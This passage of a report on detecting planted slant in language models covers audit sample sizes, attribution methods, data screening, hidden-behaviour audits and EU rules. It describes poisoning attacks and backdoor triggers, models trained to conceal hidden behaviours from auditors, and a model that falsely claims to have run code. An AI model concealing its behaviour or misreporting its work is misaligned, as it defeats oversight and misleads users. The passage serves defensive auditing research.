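Asking the right question once doesn't reveal the skew either, because fair models also criticise politicians and name brands as examples. Suppose poisoning raises the share of negative answers on a topic from 10% to 14%. A user who asks three questions about it has a 36% chance of getting at least one negative answer, compared with 27% from a clean model. Nobody could notice that difference from their own chats. The answers to all users combined would reveal it, but only the company holds the logs.

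Outsiders also can't confirm that slanted data caused a skew, because they lack the training data and an otherwise identical model trained without it. Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data.

### How many answers a comparison needs

An auditor who compares two models needs enough answers on the topic from each to tell a real difference from chance. A standard formula gives the number:

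n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of negative answers from the two models. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models don't differ, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 10% to 14%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 answers from each model. If one in 10,000 ordinary prompts concerned the topic, an auditor drawing prompts at random would need over 10 million to collect that many answers, so the auditor has to write questions about the topic instead.

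Large shifts are much easier to detect. A couple of dozen answers would be enough to reveal a jump from 0% to 40%, the change that 52 slanted examples caused in Alpaca's answers about Biden. That experiment used 200 answers per model, which would let an auditor reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 20%, but not a smaller one.

Checking many topics requires even more answers per topic. An auditor who tests 100 topics at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% by 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but each topic then needs about 2,460 answers per model instead of 1,030.

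### An audit in six steps

The auditor begins by listing topics and groups that someone has a motive to slant data about, such as election candidates, companies with close rivals, governments, vaccines and groups that often face prejudice. Local candidates and new products belong on the list too, since developers are less likely to have checked them. The list will omit any topic the auditor doesn't think of, and because it is based on motives, it can miss accidental slant.

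Next, the auditor writes prompts in pairs that differ only in the subject, the dialect or the language. One pair might ask for career advice in African American Vernacular English and in standard English. A thousand different questions are better than ten asked a hundred times each, because ten questions may all touch on the same unusual fact. The answers in a pair can differ without any slant because the subjects themselves differ, as two politicians' records always do, or because translation changed the question's tone. Pairs also miss slant that affects both answers equally.

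The third step is to run the same prompts on earlier versions of the model and on other developers' models. Without this comparison, the poisoned Alpaca looked balanced between Biden and Trump. An earlier version is the closest substitute for a clean copy, but it may already contain the slant. Other developers' models may share the slant because they trained on much of the same web data.

The auditor then scores the answers for stance as well as toxicity, because a model can give stereotyped answers while its toxicity score stays near zero. The standard bias scores that Chaudhari and colleagues tried also missed the slant they had planted. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to label each answer as negative, neutral or positive towards a named person, or as not discussing that person. They counted only the answers that discussed the person, so a gloomy answer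 about something else didn't affect the result. A stance score can still miss what an answer leaves out and which sources it cites, so the auditor should record both.

The fifth step is to check the AI judge against people who don't know which model wrote each answer, because the judge's errors hide real differences. If it mislabels one in ten answers of each kind, a true rise from 10% to 14% looks like a rise from 18% to 21.2%, and detecting it takes about 2,400 answers per model. Human raters have political views of their own, and they may miss the same things the judge misses. In medicine, a check against a database of accepted facts can supplement the judge.

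Finally, the auditor repeats the test after each update, and on several days if the chatbot searches the web. Some questions should stay secret, because companies tend to fix the answers to the ones that auditors publish. Repeated tests still miss slant that appears and disappears between rounds, such as a false story that a chatbot repeats for only a day.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

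An auditor who finds slanted answers will want to know which data caused them. One family of methods estimates how much each training example pushed the model towards a given answer. Training on an example changes the model's weights slightly, and the effect on the answer is approximately

fall in error on the answer = η × (g₁ · g₂)

where η is the size of the training step, g₁ lists how the error on the answer changes with each weight, and g₂ does the same for the example. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the answer more likely.

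In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tried to make estimates of a training example's influence more stable, because the same example can look important in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Older methods average the similarity over all of training. *f-INE* compares the full spread of values with and without the example, so it can also detect an example that matters a lot at only a few points in training. The researchers added 50 of the slanted Biden examples from the Alpaca experiment to LIMA, a set of 1,000 instruction tuning examples, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the combined set.

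Ranking the data by influence on the model's negative answers about Biden placed more than 60% of the slanted examples in the top fifth. An older method placed 44% there, and random choice would place 20%. Someone who read the whole top fifth, a little over 200 examples, would see about 30 slanted examples and 180 ordinary ones. That greatly reduces the reading, but a high rank doesn't prove that an example was planted. The method needs test questions on the affected topic, so it helps only after someone suspects a slant. It also needs versions of the model saved throughout training, which usually only the developer has.

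Tracing a model's behavior to its training data takes more computation as models get larger. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes this as a continuing obstacle, although methods based on the similarity formula need less computation than most. Different methods can also point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

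A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens, but it depends on exact matches, which is a serious limit. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source highly. It should work well for tracing a repeated slogan or a copied false claim, but it is less suited to tracing a hostile tone, which a model can express in words that none of its training examples used.

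### Recording where the data came from

Developers can find slanted data sooner if they record the source of each document when they collect it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web addresses in FineWeb, a public collection of pretraining text, against a list of state media sites, and extracted 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. With source records, a developer could count how much of its text on a country comes from that country's government, and then remove some of it or add other sources.

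*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers filtered its training data by source to remove Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They believed they were the first to do this when training a language model.

The main weakness is that an address shows who published a page, not who wrote its claims. Chinese state phrases, for example, turned up on company websites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in search results. Trained readers judged whether each of 2,183 results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting results because mainstream sites carried such content too. The paper recommends checking the content itself and measuring how well the check works in each language.

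### Screening the data before training

Automatic screening has worked much better on images than on text. The software in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each image with a few that experts have already confirmed as poisoned and others they have confirmed as clean. On a standard set of 50,000 small images, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned ones in attacks that used no trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the data. Since 2% is 1,000 images, about half of those discarded might have been clean.

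Human inspection can't reliably replace such software. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of one kind of poisoned image. Such misses could also affect their own method, since someone has to confirm the first examples.

For data that combines images and text, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter that found at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 test collections. Three older filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. But in the worst case, the new filter also flagged 16.2% of the clean examples. If 100 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a filter with those rates would catch 90 of them and discard about 16,000 clean ones.

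Filters have done poorly on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and an AI judge of quality on a dataset for teaching mathematics, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed more than half, and its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.378 out of a possible 1. The attack was meant to extract private data rather than to slant answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But the difficulty is the same, because fluent slanted text gives such filters little to detect.

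Recommender platforms have an advantage, since they can look for fake accounts as well as odd ratings.

### Planting harmless examples as a test

A developer can measure how easily its model would pick up a slant in training by planting a harmless one. It adds a few examples with a distinctive feature, such as poems that all mention the same animal, trains a test copy of the model, and counts how often the feature appears in new poems the copy writes. The PoisonForge experiments used this method.

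The test copies can also show whether an audit works, because the developer knows what is hidden in them. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used 108 such copies of a Llama model for their main test. They had planted animals, places, names or years in 10, 30 or 50 examples beside 1,000 clean ones. Their method compares each copy with the model it started from:

1. For each of 141 types of task, it measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.
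2. It collects answers to those tasks from both models and looks for words or phrases that recur in the new model's answers but never appear in the original's. It flags the model if at least 60% of the answers to a task share one.

When the researchers told the software which task to examine, it flagged 64 of the 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 checks on clean ones. It probably missed some of the other 44 because the planted material appeared too rarely to reach the 60% threshold. An attack that affects a third of the answers on a topic would go undetected for the same reason, although it could matter a great deal to users.

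Searching for repeated wording is also poorly suited to detecting a slanted tone, since a model can criticise someone in many ways. Comparing probabilities is more widely useful. Sun and colleagues report that it also identified the targeted topics in models slanted by virtual prompt injection, the method Yan and colleagues used on Alpaca. An auditor could then read the models' answers on those topics. Planting harmless words to measure susceptibility has a similar limit, since it doesn't test tone.

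### Searching a model for hidden biases

When an auditor doesn't know which topic is slanted, an AI agent can question the model and follow up on odd answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or doubting proposals to regulate AI, and most had been trained not to disclose it. The agent investigated each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses each time.

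With ordinary chat alone, the agent's ten guesses included a correct one in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool raised the rate to 58% by having another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Other tools made the agent worse. A method meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those instead. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%. These rates are generous because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a fault to find, so they don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

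In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tried to make a hidden preference easier to see before the agent starts. Their method uses the slight differences between a biased model's probabilities and the original model's, which appear even on unrelated prompts. They attach a very small set of trainable numbers to the original model and train only those numbers to imitate the suspect model. The small set can't reproduce every difference, so it tends to reproduce the most consistent one, which may be the bias. The preference then appears in answers where the suspect model didn't show it.

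The table shows the share of auditing sessions in which an agent identified the planted preference.

| Model | Planted preference | Suspect model | After amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The improvement is large, but the test favoured the method. Talaei and colleagues planted the preferences by training a model to imitate one with a hidden instruction, and the numbers their method adds work much like such an instruction. They caution that slant from ordinary data poisoning may be harder to amplify, and leave political framing and stereotypes to future work. The auditor also needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

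If an auditor is looking for a particular behaviour, brief training can reveal whether the model already leans towards it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour learns to show it openly, while a model without it has difficulty doing so. They tested a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The same restricted training produced neither angry outbursts nor recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

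The method also distinguished seven of the *AuditBench* models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. But the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviours clearly, and they haven't tried the method in a realistic audit. An auditor would have to guess the behaviour, and would need a comparison model or unrelated behaviours to judge whether the model learned unusually fast.

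Hughes and colleagues set a harder task. They built roughly 800 poisoned models and gave the auditor only the weights and the type of behaviour to look for, with no clean copy or training data. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found one. Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one found the trigger wherever the attack worked, but the researchers had included it among the candidates. No method reliably exposed every attack. For slant against a person, the equivalent of the token list is a list of names, so the auditor again has to guess who might be a target.

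### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this work for high-risk systems. These are either systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, or AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

Article 10 covers biased data, whether or not anyone planted it. Developers must document where their data came from and examine it for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 covers attacks and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components.

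An EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment also added Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Without such data, a developer may be unable to tell whether a hiring system treats one ethnic group worse than another.

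It isn't yet clear what developers must do in practice to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The duties also don't generally cover a chatbot's answers about a politician or a video feed's choice of clips, because neither is high-risk in itself. Developers of general-purpose models must separately publish a summary of their training content, which gives outsiders some information about sources but doesn't let them inspect the data.
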